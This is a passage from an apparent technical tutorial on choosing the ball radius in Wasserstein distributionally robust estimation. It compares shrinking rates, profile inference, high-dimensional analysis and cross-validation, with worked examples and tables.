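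If the distance between two sets of returns is the largest change in any single asset's return, the norm is the sum of the weights. That sum is always 1, so the penalty is the same for every portfolio. As with the newsvendor, the radius changes the investor's certificate but not her decision, which here is the portfolio.

If the distance is instead the sum of the changes over all assets, as in the paper's experiments, the norm is the largest weight. A radius of 0.01 then adds 0.51 to the worst-case loss of a portfolio with everything in one asset, but only 0.051 to that of an equal split. As the radius grows, this penalty outweighs all the information in the data about the assets, which explains the equal split mentioned in the first section. The portfolio becomes exactly equal at some finite radius. The same happens for Euclidean distance, and also if the ball excludes returns below −100%.

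Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated ten assets with expected returns from 3% to 30%. They trained portfolios on 30, 300 and 3,000 samples and averaged the weights over 200 training sets. At all three sample sizes, the weights approached 10% each as the radius increased. A modeller who fixes the radius large enough to make the weights equal will hold the equal split even with unlimited data, which would clearly show that one asset's average return is ten times another's.

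### A fixed radius with no finite limit

A predictor can converge to the robust optimum only if one exists. *Distributionally Robust Local Non-parametric Conditional Estimation* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the estimate diverges. The task is to estimate the mean of an outcome Y when a feature X equals x₀. Few samples, if any, have exactly that value, so the method also uses samples nearby. The ambiguity set lets an adversary move every sample by up to ε, rather than by ε on average. The estimate minimises the worst-case expected squared error over the probability mass that ends up at x₀.

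In the example, Y is unrelated to X, never negative, and exceeds any given value with positive probability. The true conditional mean is finite, but if the radius stays fixed and samples keep appearing within ε of x₀, the estimate goes to infinity with probability one.

The adversary does this by choosing which samples count. It can move a single sample to x₀ and keep all others away, so the expected loss at x₀ is the loss of that sample alone. The worst case is the most extreme sample on either side, so the estimate ends up about halfway between the smallest and largest Y among the samples within ε of x₀. The smallest stays near zero but the largest keeps growing as data arrive, so more data make the estimate worse. If Y has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and ε is small, the estimate averages about 2.6 with 100 samples in range and about 6.0 with 100,000.

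The divergence depends on conditioning on a single point. The general method of Nguyen and colleagues conditions on a neighbourhood of x₀ instead. If the neighbourhood's radius exceeds ε, the adversary cannot move samples near x₀ out of the neighbourhood, so an extreme sample can no longer be the only one that counts. In experiments on handwritten digits, Nguyen and colleagues set ε to a fraction of the neighbourhood's radius. Cross-validation typically selected 13% with 50 or 100 training images, and 6% with 500.

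At ε = 0, a neighbourhood just large enough to contain the k nearest samples gives the k-nearest-neighbour estimate, the average outcome of those samples. That estimate is consistent if the conditional mean varies continuously with the feature and k grows without limit but more slowly than n.

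## How fast should the radius shrink?

Consistency requires only that the radius tend to zero. To compare rates, write ε = a × n^(−κ), where a is a positive constant and a larger exponent κ makes the ball shrink faster. The right exponent depends on the aim:

| Aim | Order of the radius | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| The ball contains the true distribution, in dimension m above 2 | n^(−1/m) | 2^m times as much |
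| The ball contains some distribution with the true best parameters | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Lowest expected loss on new data, for a smooth loss with few parameters | n^(−1), or radius zero | 2 times as much |
| Protection against a fixed distribution shift | constant | none suffices |

### Covering the distribution or only its best parameters

In high dimensions, the empirical distribution stays far from the true distribution P even with many samples. Suppose the data are uniform in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A ten-dimensional sphere of radius r has volume 2.55 × r¹⁰, so 1,000 spheres of radius 0.42, one around each of 1,000 samples, fill less than half the cube. More than half of P's mass is then over 0.42 away from the nearest sample, so the Wasserstein distance between P and the empirical distribution is at least 0.21. Because the volume is proportional to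 r¹⁰, halving this distance takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many samples.

Concentration inequalities, which bound the distance from above, give the same rate of n^(−1/m). In their 2021 tutorial, Blanchet and colleagues call the resulting radius pessimistic because it does not depend on the loss. A ball that contains P protects against every Lipschitz loss, but the modeller uses only one. For any single model, the average training loss differs from the expected loss by about the loss's standard deviation divided by √n, whatever the dimension.

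A confidence region for the best parameters θ* needs a much smaller radius than covering P does, because the ball only has to contain some distribution whose best parameters are θ*. For example, to estimate the centre of the cube under squared error, we can shift all samples by the error in the sample mean, which gives a distribution with the right mean. With 1,000 samples, this takes a radius of about 0.03, while covering P takes at least 0.21. With a million samples, the radii are about 0.001 and at least 0.1.

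The same reasoning applies to other smooth losses. At θ*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters has mean zero under P. By the central limit theorem, its average over n samples is of order 1/√n, and moving each sample by a distance of that order can bring the average to zero. The constant a depends on the loss and the confidence level.

### The three-regime theorem

What each rate does to the predictor itself is the subject of a theorem by Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*. The main idea takes only a few lines. As the first section noted, the worst-case loss over a small order-2 ball is approximately the average loss plus ε × S(θ), where the sensitivity S(θ) is the root mean squared gradient of the loss with respect to the data. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at θ*, and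 θ̂ the parameters from empirical risk minimisation. Near θ̂, the average loss has slope H(θ − θ̂). Robust training finds the point where the two slopes cancel:

H(θ − θ̂) + ε∇S = 0, so θₙ ≈ θ̂ − εb, where b = H⁻¹∇S(θ*).

Robust training thus shifts the ordinary parameters by a nearly fixed amount towards lower sensitivity. The ordinary parameters miss θ* by about Z/√n, where Z is normal with mean zero. The total error is

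θₙ − θ* ≈ Z/√n − εb.

The first term is noise and the second is bias. Which of them is larger depends on κ:

- If κ < ½, the bias dominates. The error divided by ε converges to −b, and the predictor approaches θ* more slowly than empirical risk minimisation does.
- If κ = ½, bias and noise are of the same order, and √n(θₙ − θ*) converges in distribution to Z − ab.
- If κ > ½, the bias vanishes relative to the noise, and √n(θₙ − θ*) converges in distribution to Z, exactly as for empirical risk minimisation.

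The 2021 tutorial restates the theorem but gives Z − b as the limit for slow rates. This must be a misprint, because the noise divided by ε goes to zero at those rates.

The theorem assumes independent samples, a loss that is twice differentiable and convex in the parameters, and a unique θ* in the interior of the allowed range. It also excludes the distance that yields the square-root Lasso, whose penalty has kinks.

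In the one-feature regression from the previous section, b is 1 and Z has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the consequences with a million samples. Excess loss is the out-of-sample loss minus the lowest achievable loss.

| Radius rule | Radius | Size of bias | Standard error | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/10) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.067 |
| n^(−1/4) | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
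| n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| n^(−3/4) | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| zero | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The first rule is the one for covering P in ten dimensions. It is far too slow for prediction.

Blanchet and colleagues recommend κ = ½. This is the only exponent at which robust training has a first-order effect without slowing convergence, though that effect is not necessarily an improvement.

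### Why the 1/√n rate raises the expected loss

Close to θ*, the excess loss is approximately ½(θₙ − θ*)ᵀH(θₙ − θ*). We insert the error Z/√n − εb with ε = a/√n and average over training sets. The cross term between noise and bias drops out because Z has mean zero, which leaves

expected excess loss ≈ (1/2n) × ( E[ZᵀHZ] + a² bᵀHb ).

The first term is the excess loss of empirical risk minimisation. The second is positive for every positive a, unless b is zero. So for a smooth loss with a fixed number of parameters and nonzero b, a radius of a/√n with any positive a raises the expected loss by an amount of order 1/n. In the one-feature regression, the expected excess loss is (1 + a²)/n, so a radius of 1/√n gives twice the excess loss of empirical risk minimisation.

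For any sequence of radii that tends to zero, robust training does not make up for a worse average by producing fewer very bad training sets. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) shows this using increasing convex functions of the excess loss, such as its square, which give extra weight to bad outcomes. For large n, the expected value of any such function is at least as high under robust training as under empirical risk minimisation, up to a negligible error.

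The proof splits the robust predictor's excess loss into three parts: the excess loss of ordinary training, a positive constant from the bias, and the cross term. Because Z and −Z are equally likely, the cross term averages zero even when we hold the first part fixed, so it only adds spread. In the one-feature regression, the excess loss is above 4/n in 4.6% of training sets with ordinary training and in 16% with a radius of 1/√n.

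Lam's result also covers divergence balls, with √r in place of ε. In the previous section's example of forecasting an event with probability 0.3, a chi-squared ball of size r = 1/n moves the forecast by one standard error and doubles the expected excess loss, as in the regression. The theorem extends to ridge regression, which penalises the squared coefficients, and to regularised Bayesian methods.

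The exception is b = 0, where the comparison is inconclusive. The newsvendor from the previous section, whose order does not depend on the radius, is one such case.

### Subtracting the bias

If the bias causes the harm, one could remove it after training, as Xie and Huo (2023) propose in *Adjusted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimator in Statistical Learning*. They estimate b from the training data and add εb back to the robust parameters. When the radius shrinks at the 1/√n rate, the adjusted parameters are asymptotically unbiased and have a lower asymptotic mean squared error than the robust parameters.

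However, their limiting distribution is that of Z, which is also the limit for empirical risk minimisation. In linear regression the two methods coincide exactly. The robust coefficients lie where the slope of the root mean squared error cancels the slope of the penalty, and rearranging that condition gives

θ̂ = θₙ + εσₙ Σ̂⁻¹ θₙ/‖θₙ‖,

where σₙ is the root mean squared residual of the robust predictor and Σ̂ the matrix of average products of the features. The second term on the right is the correction that Xie and Huo add, so their method returns the least-squares coefficients that the modeller could have computed in the first place.

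Xie and Huo tested the method on linear and logistic regressions with two features, using 500 to 2,000 samples, constants a from 1.5 to 3, and five simulated datasets for each sample size. The adjusted parameters had a lower mean squared error than the robust ones throughout. Xie and Huo did not include empirical risk minimisation, but their linear experiment effectively compares it with robust training, and the result matches the three-regime theorem's prediction.

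A more informative histogram in the same paper shows that the parameter errors of a robust logistic regression trained on 200 samples are already close to normally distributed, with a nonzero mean. With two uncorrelated features, the large-sample theory seems to describe quite small samples well.

### Radii of order 1/n

A well-chosen ridge penalty lowers the mean squared error of least squares. Lam explains that this is consistent with the impossibility result because the gain is of order 1/n², while the excess loss itself is of order 1/n. The expected excess loss contains a term proportional to ε/n, which the first-order formula omits and which can be negative. If ε is of order 1/n, this term and the bias term ε² are both of order 1/n², and the first can outweigh the second. Lam adds that the same radius changes the excess loss of individual training sets by amounts of order n^(−3/2), which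 is larger than the gain.

A regression with d features shows where the gain comes from. Let the noise have variance one, and let the features be uncorrelated in the sample, each with a mean square of one. With Euclidean distance, the robust coefficient vector is the least-squares vector shortened by about ε, and

expected excess loss ≈ d/n − 2ε(d − 1)/(n‖θ*‖) + ε².

Estimation errors at right angles to θ* always make the estimated vector longer, so shortening it helps. There are d − 1 such directions, so a single feature has none, and every positive radius then raises the expected loss. With more than one feature, the oracle radius is about (d − 1)/(n‖θ*‖). The table shows the results for 20 features and a coefficient vector of length one.

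| Samples | Excess loss at radius zero | Oracle radius | Change with oracle radius | Change with radius 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.096 | −8% | −8% |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | −0.9% | +0.7% |
| 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | −0.09% | +3.7% |

With 200 samples, the 1/√n rule does almost as well as the oracle radius. With 2,000 samples it is slightly harmful, and the harm approaches 5% as n grows. So the impossibility result is correct in the limit but misleading at 200 samples.

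The clearest case of a 1/n radius is in estimating a precision matrix, the inverse of a covariance matrix. Viet Anh Nguyen, Daniel Kuhn and Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani proposed a robust estimator for normal data, whose ball contains the normal distributions within an order-2 distance ε of the one with the sample covariance. They argued for a radius of order 1/√n, the order of the distance between the estimated and the true distribution, although their experiments suggested a faster rate. Blanchet and Si (2019) later proved, in *Optimal Uncertainty Size in Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, that the radius with the lowest expected Stein loss, a measure of error derived from the likelihood, is of order 1/n.

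In one dimension, the precision is 1/σ², where σ is the true standard deviation. If s is the estimate of σ and ε is the radius, the robust estimate of the precision is 1/(s + ε)². A positive radius helps because 1/s² is too high on average, even though s² is right on average. The excess is of order 1/n, so a correction of order 1/n is enough, and the optimal radius is about 1.5σ/n.

With 100 samples, the optimal radius is 0.015σ, while s typically differs from σ by about 0.07σ. The optimal ball therefore contains the true distribution in only about one training set in six. Compared with a radius of zero, the optimal radius lowers the expected Stein loss by about 4% with 100 samples and by less than half a percent with 1,000.

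Blanchet and Si checked the rate by simulation, finding the best radius at each sample size and fitting a power of n. In one dimension, with 5,000 trials per sample size, the fitted exponent was −1.004. In three and five dimensions, with only 100 trials and at most 400 samples, the exponents were −1.03 and −0.92. The 95% interval for five dimensions, −0.97 to −0.86, excludes −1, so the rate may appear only at larger sample sizes there. The proof depends on an explicit formula for this estimator, so every other model would need its own analysis.

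### When a larger radius pays

The first-order theory assumes that the loss is smooth, that the number of parameters is fixed, and that n is large enough for a quadratic approximation of the loss around θ* to be accurate. Robust training can lower the expected loss when one of these assumptions fails.

Near-collinear features increase the sample size n that is needed. In the 2021 tutorial's simulations, described in the first section, each of the 1,000 datasets had 100 samples, the true coefficients were either 0.5 and 0.5 or 1 and 0, and the noise had variance one. Robust training made the estimated coefficients of near-collinear features more stable but shrank them towards zero.

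At the correlation of 0.95, the data determine the sum of the two coefficients well, with a standard error of 0.10, but their difference poorly, with a standard error of 0.63. Large-sample approximations to the closed form show how a radius of 0.1, which is 1/√n, changes the estimates. If the true coefficients are both 0.5, it reduces the scatter of the difference by about three quarters and biases the estimated sum only slightly, from 1 to 0.93. The expected excess loss falls from 0.020 to about 0.016. If the true coefficients are 1 and 0, the penalty pulls the estimates together although the true values differ, and the expected excess loss rises to about 0.029. Greater stability therefore improves predictions only if the true coefficients are similar, and the modeller cannot tell whether they are from the data when the features are this close to collinear.

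In the favourable case, the 1/√n rule helps up to about 4,000 samples. As the sample size goes to infinity, the rule raises the expected excess loss by a quarter.

If the features are perfectly collinear, many coefficient vectors share the lowest expected loss. Blanchet and colleagues show that robust training with a radius shrinking at the 1/√n rate favours the solutions with lower sensitivity among these. The modeller therefore gets lower sensitivity without a higher expected loss.

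With many features, the gain can even be of first order if most of the true coefficients are zero. One example is the square-root Lasso with 20 uncorrelated features, where one has a coefficient of 1 and the rest have coefficients of 0. Under least squares, each coefficient adds 1/n to the expected excess loss, for a total of 20/n. With a radius of 1/√n, the Lasso sets most of the irrelevant coefficients to exactly zero, so the irrelevant coefficients add only 0.15/n each. The relevant coefficient adds 2/n because of its bias. The total is 4.9/n, about a quarter of the least-squares total, and the advantage persists as n grows. Neither theorem applies here because the penalty has a kink at zero, so the vector b does not exist. Lam also lists sparse, high-dimensional problems as an exception.

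Losses without curvature are another exception. Suppose a modeller chooses between a safe option that always loses 0 and a risky one whose loss averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 1. From 100 samples, ordinary training wrongly picks the risky option 31% of the time. A chi-squared ball with √r = 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.1 to the risky option and reduces the error rate to 7%. But if the risky option's loss averaged −0.05, it would be the better choice, and the same penalty would raise the error rate from 31% to 69%. Lam cites work by John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong in which chi-squared balls make the excess loss shrink at rate 1/n instead of 1/√n in certain problems of this kind. As in the example, the benefit depends on the better option also being less variable.

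Tail-sensitive objectives reduce the effective sample size. If a modeller minimises the average of the worst 1% of losses over 1,000 samples, only about ten samples determine the objective for any given model. The small-sample argument for robust training can therefore apply even when the dataset is large.

A modeller may care about the size of individual losses as well as their average. Lam discusses results by Jun-ya Gotoh, Michael Kim and Andrew Lim on a penalty closely related to divergence balls. A small penalty of size λ raises the expected loss in proportion to λ² but lowers the variance of the loss in proportion to λ. For example, if an event has probability 0.3, forecasting 0.39 instead of 0.3 raises the expected squared error by 4%, from 0.210 to 0.218, but reduces the error's standard deviation by almost half and the largest possible loss from 0.49 to 0.37.

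Lam objects that a predictor is usually applied to many cases, so this variance averages out, and that a modeller who fears large losses should put that concern in the loss function. The objection is weaker when the predictor is used for a few large decisions and a single bad outcome cannot be offset later.

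## Can the radius be computed from the data by a formula?

A rate such as a/√n does not specify the constant a. Blanchet and colleagues (2016) derive the constant from the data with a method they call Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference (profile inference). The method aims to construct the confidence region for the true best parameters θ* described in the first section.

### Finding the smallest ball

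If the loss is convex in the parameters, θ is best for a distribution Q exactly when the gradient of the loss with respect to θ averages zero under Q. The profile function gives, for each θ, the distance from the empirical distribution to the nearest distribution that meets this condition. Finding that nearest distribution is a projection. The profile function is zero at the ordinary parameters θ̂, because the gradient there averages zero over the samples. A ball of radius ε contains a distribution for which θ* is best exactly when the profile function at θ* is at most ε. For this to happen with 95% probability, the radius must be the 95% quantile of the profile function at θ*.

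The earlier regression with Y = X + noise shows how to find this quantile. At the true coefficient of 1, the gradient is proportional to the residual e times the feature x. This product has mean zero under the true distribution P, but its average over n samples is about G/√n, where G is a standard normal variable. Moving a sample's feature by a small amount Δ changes the product by (e − x)Δ, because it alters both the feature and the residual. The smallest movement that brings the average to zero shifts each sample in proportion to e − x, whose mean square is 2, so the root mean squared movement is |G|/√(2n). Its 95% quantile is 1.96/√(2n), or 1.39/√n, which gives a radius of 0.14 with 100 samples.

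For order-2 balls in general, Blanchet and colleagues prove that n times the squared profile function at θ* converges in distribution to

max over ξ of { ξᵀH − ¼ E‖ξᵀD‖² }

Here H is a normal random vector with the same covariance matrix as the gradients, D is the matrix of derivatives of the gradient with respect to the data, and the norm is the one in the penalty. For Euclidean distance, the maximum is HᵀM⁻¹H, where M = E[DDᵀ]. The radius is larger when the gradients are noisy and smaller when moving the data slightly changes them a lot. In the example, H is standard normal and M is 2. The theorem requires the gradient to vary smoothly with the data and M to be invertible.

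In the example, the confidence region for θ* is approximately θ̂ ± 1.96/√n, the usual confidence interval. The robust coefficient, about θ̂ − 1.39/√n, lies inside it. Blanchet and colleagues prove that the robust coefficient always lies inside the region in linear and logistic regression, and they take this as a sign that the rule is consistent with the goal of estimating θ*. However, this does not favour the robust coefficient over θ̂, which lies at the centre of the region.

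### The algorithm

H and D depend on the unknown P and θ*. In the 2021 tutorial, Blanchet and colleagues replace them by estimates, which leads to four steps:

1. Train a predictor by empirical risk minimisation. Compute the gradient of the loss at each sample and the covariance matrix Σ̂ of these gradients.
2. Draw k random vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ̂. Insert each into the limit law, with sample averages in place of expectations, and let η be the 95% quantile of the results.
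3. Set ε = √(η/n) and train the robust predictor with this radius.
4. Return its parameters.

The tutorial suggests k = log(n) as one valid choice, since the theory only requires k to grow with n. With 200 samples, that gives about five draws, too few to determine a 95% quantile. Draws take little computation, so a modeller should use thousands.

When the maximum is hard to compute, an upper bound can replace it. The 2016 paper gives a simple bound for logistic regression with an order-1 ball on the features. The resulting radius is 1/√n times the 95% quantile of the norm of simulated normal vectors whose covariance is the matrix of average products of the features. For one standardised feature, the radius is 1.96/√n.

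The documentation page *Tuning of the Wasserstein radius hyperparameter* describes how skwdro, a software package for robust training, implements the tutorial's method alongside a grid search with cross-validation. The page warns that the method fails for the newsvendor. Each additional newspaper costs him 1 if demand falls short of his order and saves him 3 if demand exceeds it, and a small change in demand alters neither number. D is therefore zero, and the formula returns an infinite radius. The order-2 radius of the smallest ball actually shrinks like n^(−3/4), because the adversary only has to move a share of about 1/√n of the samples across the order quantity, each by a distance of about 1/√n. According to the tutorial, later work extends the limit law to gradients that jump.

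### Coverage and loss

This derivation does not involve the out-of-sample loss. In the one-feature regression, a radius of a/√n gives an expected excess loss of (1 + a²)/n. Profile inference sets a to 1.39, so the excess loss is 2.9/n, nearly three times that of empirical risk minimisation.

The profile radius can be compared with the oracle radius in the previous section's regression, which has 20 uncorrelated features, noise of variance one and a coefficient vector of length one. The limit law is half a chi-squared variable with 20 degrees of freedom, so the profile radius is 3.96/√n. Changes in excess loss are relative to ordinary least squares.

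| Samples | Oracle radius | Change in excess loss | Profile radius | Change in excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.096 | −8% | 0.28 | +26% |
| 2,000 | 0.0095 | −0.9% | 0.089 | +62% |
| 20,000 | 0.00095 | −0.09% | 0.028 | +73% |

The profile radius, which the tutorial calls optimal, is optimal for coverage because its ball is the smallest that yields a 95% confidence region. A modeller who wants accurate predictions has no reason to require 95% confidence. Lowering the confidence level lowers the radius, but the derivation does not determine which level gives the lowest loss.

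### The square-root Lasso

The limit law requires the number of features d to stay fixed, so it no longer applies when there are more features than samples. For the square-root Lasso, which measures movement by the largest change in any feature, Blanchet and colleagues instead bound the profile function directly.

Scale the features to mean square one and the noise e to variance one. For each feature j, let Zⱼ be the sum over samples of noise times feature, divided by √n. The bound is

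(profile function at θ*)² ≤ (largest |Zⱼ|)² / (n × Var|e|),

up to a factor that tends to one. With normal noise, each Zⱼ is standard normal. The probability that any of d such variables exceeds a value t in size is at most 2d times the probability in one tail. For a failure probability α, this gives t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)), where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution.

The denominator measures how easily the adversary can change the gradient. Moving a feature changes the gradient directly, but it also changes the residual through θ*, and the second effect can partly cancel the first. Since θ* is unknown, Blanchet and colleagues use the least favourable case, in which the mean squared effect is the variance of |e|. The mean of |e| is √(2/π), so this variance is 1 − 2/π = (π − 2)/π. Taking the square root of the whole bound gives

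ε = √(π/(π − 2)) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √n.

With 100 features, 200 samples and α = 0.05, the quantile is 3.48 and the factor is 1.66, so ε = 0.41.

The factor appears as π/(π − 2), without the square root, in the tutorial and in the introduction and a remark of the 2016 paper. This makes the factor 2.75 and the radius 0.68. It must be an error, because two theorems in the 2016 paper bound the squared distance by a multiple of π/(π − 2), and the radius is the square root of that bound.

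The error matters in practice. Suppose one of the 100 features has a true coefficient of 1, the others have coefficients of 0, and the features are uncorrelated. Large-sample approximations give these results:

| Choice of radius | Radius | Coefficient of the relevant feature | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Factor 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
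| Factor √(π/(π − 2)) | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Factor π/(π − 2), as printed | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

With normally distributed features, least squares has an expected excess loss of about 1.0 here. The correct profile radius reduces this by about 80%, while the printed radius reduces it by only about 15%. The factor would be 1 if all true coefficients were zero, because moving a feature would then leave the residuals unchanged. The usual rule from high-dimensional statistics also uses a factor of 1. It sets the penalty just large enough to exceed the slope of the root mean squared error at the true coefficients. Both rules make the radius proportional to √(log d/n) when d is large, and Blanchet and colleagues cite this agreement as support for profile inference. Neither rule requires an estimate of the noise variance.

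### Experiments against cross-validation

In their 2016 paper, Blanchet and colleagues compare the profile radius for the square-root Lasso with a radius chosen by cross-validation. They simulate data in which three features have coefficients of 3, 2 and 1.5, the rest have coefficients of zero, and neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, so no predictor can have an expected squared error below 100. They repeat each experiment 100 times and test on 10,000 simulated cases.

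They also used data on 442 diabetes patients with 64 predictors, and randomly split the patients 100 times into 142 training and 300 test cases. The table shows the average squared error on the test data.

| Data | Training samples | Profile radius | Cross-validation | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 features | 350 | 122.6 | 117.3 | 702.7 |
| 300 features | 700 | 118.0 | 115.5 | 178.4 |
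| 300 features | 3,500 | 108.4 | 113.8 | 114.8 |
| 300 features | 10,000 | 106.0 | 112.8 | 107.7 |
| 600 features | 350 | 109.5 | 104.5 | not possible |
| 600 features | 700 | 103.2 | 99.9 | 699.1 |
| 600 features | 3,500 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 102.0 |
| 600 features | 10,000 | 94.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Diabetes | 142 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.38 |

With few samples, both methods are far better than least squares, and cross-validation is 2% to 5% better than the profile radius. Cross-validation's advantage fits the theory, since the profile radius is larger than prediction requires. But the profile radius needs only one robust training run, while cross-validation trains a predictor for every candidate radius and every fold.

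At 3,500 samples and above, the profile radius gives lower error than cross-validation, but this is weak evidence against cross-validation. With 300 features and 10,000 samples, the cross-validated predictor's training error lies between those of the predictors with zero radius and the profile radius, which suggests that its radius does too. Yet its test error is the highest of the three. Test error normally falls and then rises as the radius grows, so an intermediate radius should not give the highest error. Several test errors for 600 features are also below 100, which suggests that the test set is unrepresentative.

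In the simulations, the certificate was at least 100, the lowest achievable loss, in 96% to 98% of runs, close to the 95% that Blanchet and colleagues had aimed for. The trained predictor's loss is higher than 100, so the certificate may bound that loss less often.

### As many parameters as samples

The four-step algorithm begins with ordinary training, which is unreliable when the number of parameters is close to the number of samples. With more parameters than samples, least squares usually fits the data perfectly. All residuals are then zero, which makes all gradients zero, so the algorithm returns a radius of zero even though regularisation is most useful in this case.

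In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022) take a different approach, which targets low error. They let the number of samples n and the number of parameters d go to infinity together at a fixed ratio ρ = d/n, and calculate the robust predictor's error at each radius. The modeller can then plot error against radius and pick the radius with the lowest error, without training any predictors.

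The model is linear, with a true coefficient vector θ₀, independent noise, and independent normal features of variance 1/d. For such features, the excess squared prediction error equals ‖θₙ − θ₀‖²/d, the average squared error of the estimated coefficients. This average converges to a fixed number, even though the individual estimates remain random.

To find the limiting error, Aolaritei and colleagues first write robust training as a min-max problem over two vectors, one for the errors in the coefficients and one for the adversary. A random n × d matrix of feature values links the two. They then use the convex Gaussian minimax theorem to replace the matrix with two independent random vectors, which does not change the limit. In the simpler problem, essentially only the lengths of the original two vectors matter, so it reduces to minimising over two numbers and maximising over two others.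 One of these four numbers is the square root of the limiting error.

The inputs to this problem are the loss, the ratio ρ, the radius, the noise distribution and the mean square of the true coefficients. The radius must be of order 1/√n. For order-1 balls, the theorem covers convex losses that grow at most linearly. For order-2 balls and general losses, it requires a smooth loss, a bounded set of parameters and an upper limit on the radius. In that case, the modeller also has to solve two such problems and compare their values. Squared error is simpler because it has a closed form.

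Aolaritei and colleagues ran simulations in which about 10% of the coefficients were nonzero, their mean square was 1 and the noise variance was 0.1. With ρ = 0.8, they compared the predicted curve with averages over five simulated datasets at several dimensions from 500 to 2,500, using absolute error with an order-1 ball and squared error with an order-2 ball. The curves differed slightly at finite dimensions, but the lowest error was roughly the same. At ρ = 1.2, the lowest error was higher. They also tested features with Bernoulli and Poisson distributions and report that the theory holds beyond normal features.

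Known formulas for ridge regression give the limiting error for the experiment with squared error and ρ = 0.8. The radius is measured in standard deviations of a feature, and the profile radii are for 500 parameters and 625 samples.

| Choice of radius | Radius | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0.40 |
| Four-step algorithm | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Profile inference with true coefficients and noise | 0.28 | 0.19 |
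| Lowest error | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| A larger radius | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Profile inference gave too large a radius with 20 features and 200 samples, but here the radius is too small. The algorithm makes it even smaller by using least squares, which gives residuals much smaller than the true noise and coefficients that are too large. With the true noise and coefficients, the profile radius does almost as well as the best radius.

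The high-dimensional method has a similar weakness, because it depends on the noise distribution and the size of the coefficients, which a modeller does not know. The variance of the outcome, 1.1 in this model, is the noise variance plus the mean square of the coefficients. The total can be estimated easily from the data, but separating the two parts takes further estimation. Rough estimates may suffice, since every radius from 0.28 to 0.48 keeps the excess loss below 0.2. The assumption of uncorrelated features is probably the greater obstacle in real data.

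### Correcting the training loss

Another way to target low loss is to estimate how far the training loss at each radius understates the loss on new data. Garud Iyengar, Henry Lam and Tianyu Wang proposed a formula for this in 2023, called the Optimizer's Information Criterion. It generalises Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models.

Each sample pulls the parameters slightly towards values that suit it. Write ψᵢ/n for the shift that sample i causes. This shift changes the loss on sample i by about ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₙ)·ψᵢ/n, an advantage that new data would not have. Removing the average advantage gives

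estimated loss = training loss − (1/n²) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₙ)·ψᵢ.

For a constant prediction from ten samples, a training loss of 0.9 becomes an estimate of 1.08, close to the true average of 1.1. The modeller computes the estimate at several radii and picks the radius with the lowest estimate. This takes one training run per radius, whereas cross-validation needs several.

In the regression with 20 features, the estimate can be worked out by hand. Apart from a constant, it is approximately

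ε² − 2ε(d − 1)/(n‖θ̂‖),

which is lowest at ε = (d − 1)/(n‖θ̂‖). This is the oracle radius from the previous section with the estimated coefficients in place of the true ones. With 200 samples it is typically about 0.09, against 0.28 from profile inference.

The correction is a first-order approximation and becomes inaccurate when d is close to n. In the simulation with ρ = 0.8, least squares has a training loss of 0.02. The criterion corrects this to about 0.05, but the true loss is 0.5. An error this large at radius zero would lead to choosing radii that are much too small. The method also requires a loss smooth enough for the shifts ψᵢ to be computed.

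### A projection for portfolios

Profile inference, as described so far, relies on the average gradient being zero, a condition that is linear in the distribution. In *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections*, Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025) extend the method to an investor who trades continuously and whose best achievable result depends nonlinearly on the distribution.

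The investor knows the volatility of each stock but not its drift, the average rate at which its price grows. She treats the drift as random and estimates its distribution from average returns in separate past periods, such as weeks. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around this estimate. The adversary chooses a distribution for the drift once, at the start, whereas in the more common approach it can lower the drift anew at every moment, and the pessimism accumulates. The radius is computed with a projection adapted to the investor's problem.

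In tests on simulated and real prices, the method was less pessimistic at matched radii than the approach in which an adversary acts repeatedly. With frequent trading, it also outperformed a robust portfolio that plans only one period ahead. These comparisons support placing the ball around the distribution of the drift, but they do not isolate the effect of the rule for choosing the radius.

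## How is the radius chosen by cross-validation?

Cross-validation estimates the loss on new data directly. For each of several candidate radii, it trains a robust predictor on part of the samples and measures the predictor's loss on the remaining samples. Unlike the formulas in the previous section, it needs no estimate of the noise and no theory for the particular model, but it takes many training runs.

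### The two procedures

The simplest version is the hold-out method, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe as follows:

1. Split the n samples into a training part, say 80%, and a validation part.
2. Choose a grid of candidate radii, including zero.
3. Train a robust predictor on the training part at every candidate radius.
4. Compute the average loss of each predictor on the validation part. This is the ordinary loss, not the worst case.
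5. Return the predictor with the lowest validation loss.

This version never trains on the validation part. Many modellers add a step and retrain on all n samples with the selected radius.

In k-fold cross-validation, every sample serves for both training and validation:

1. Split the samples into k folds of equal size, often five or ten.
2. For each fold, train on the other k − 1 folds at every candidate radius and compute the validation losses on the fold.
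3. Combine the results into a single radius.
4. Retrain on all n samples with this radius.

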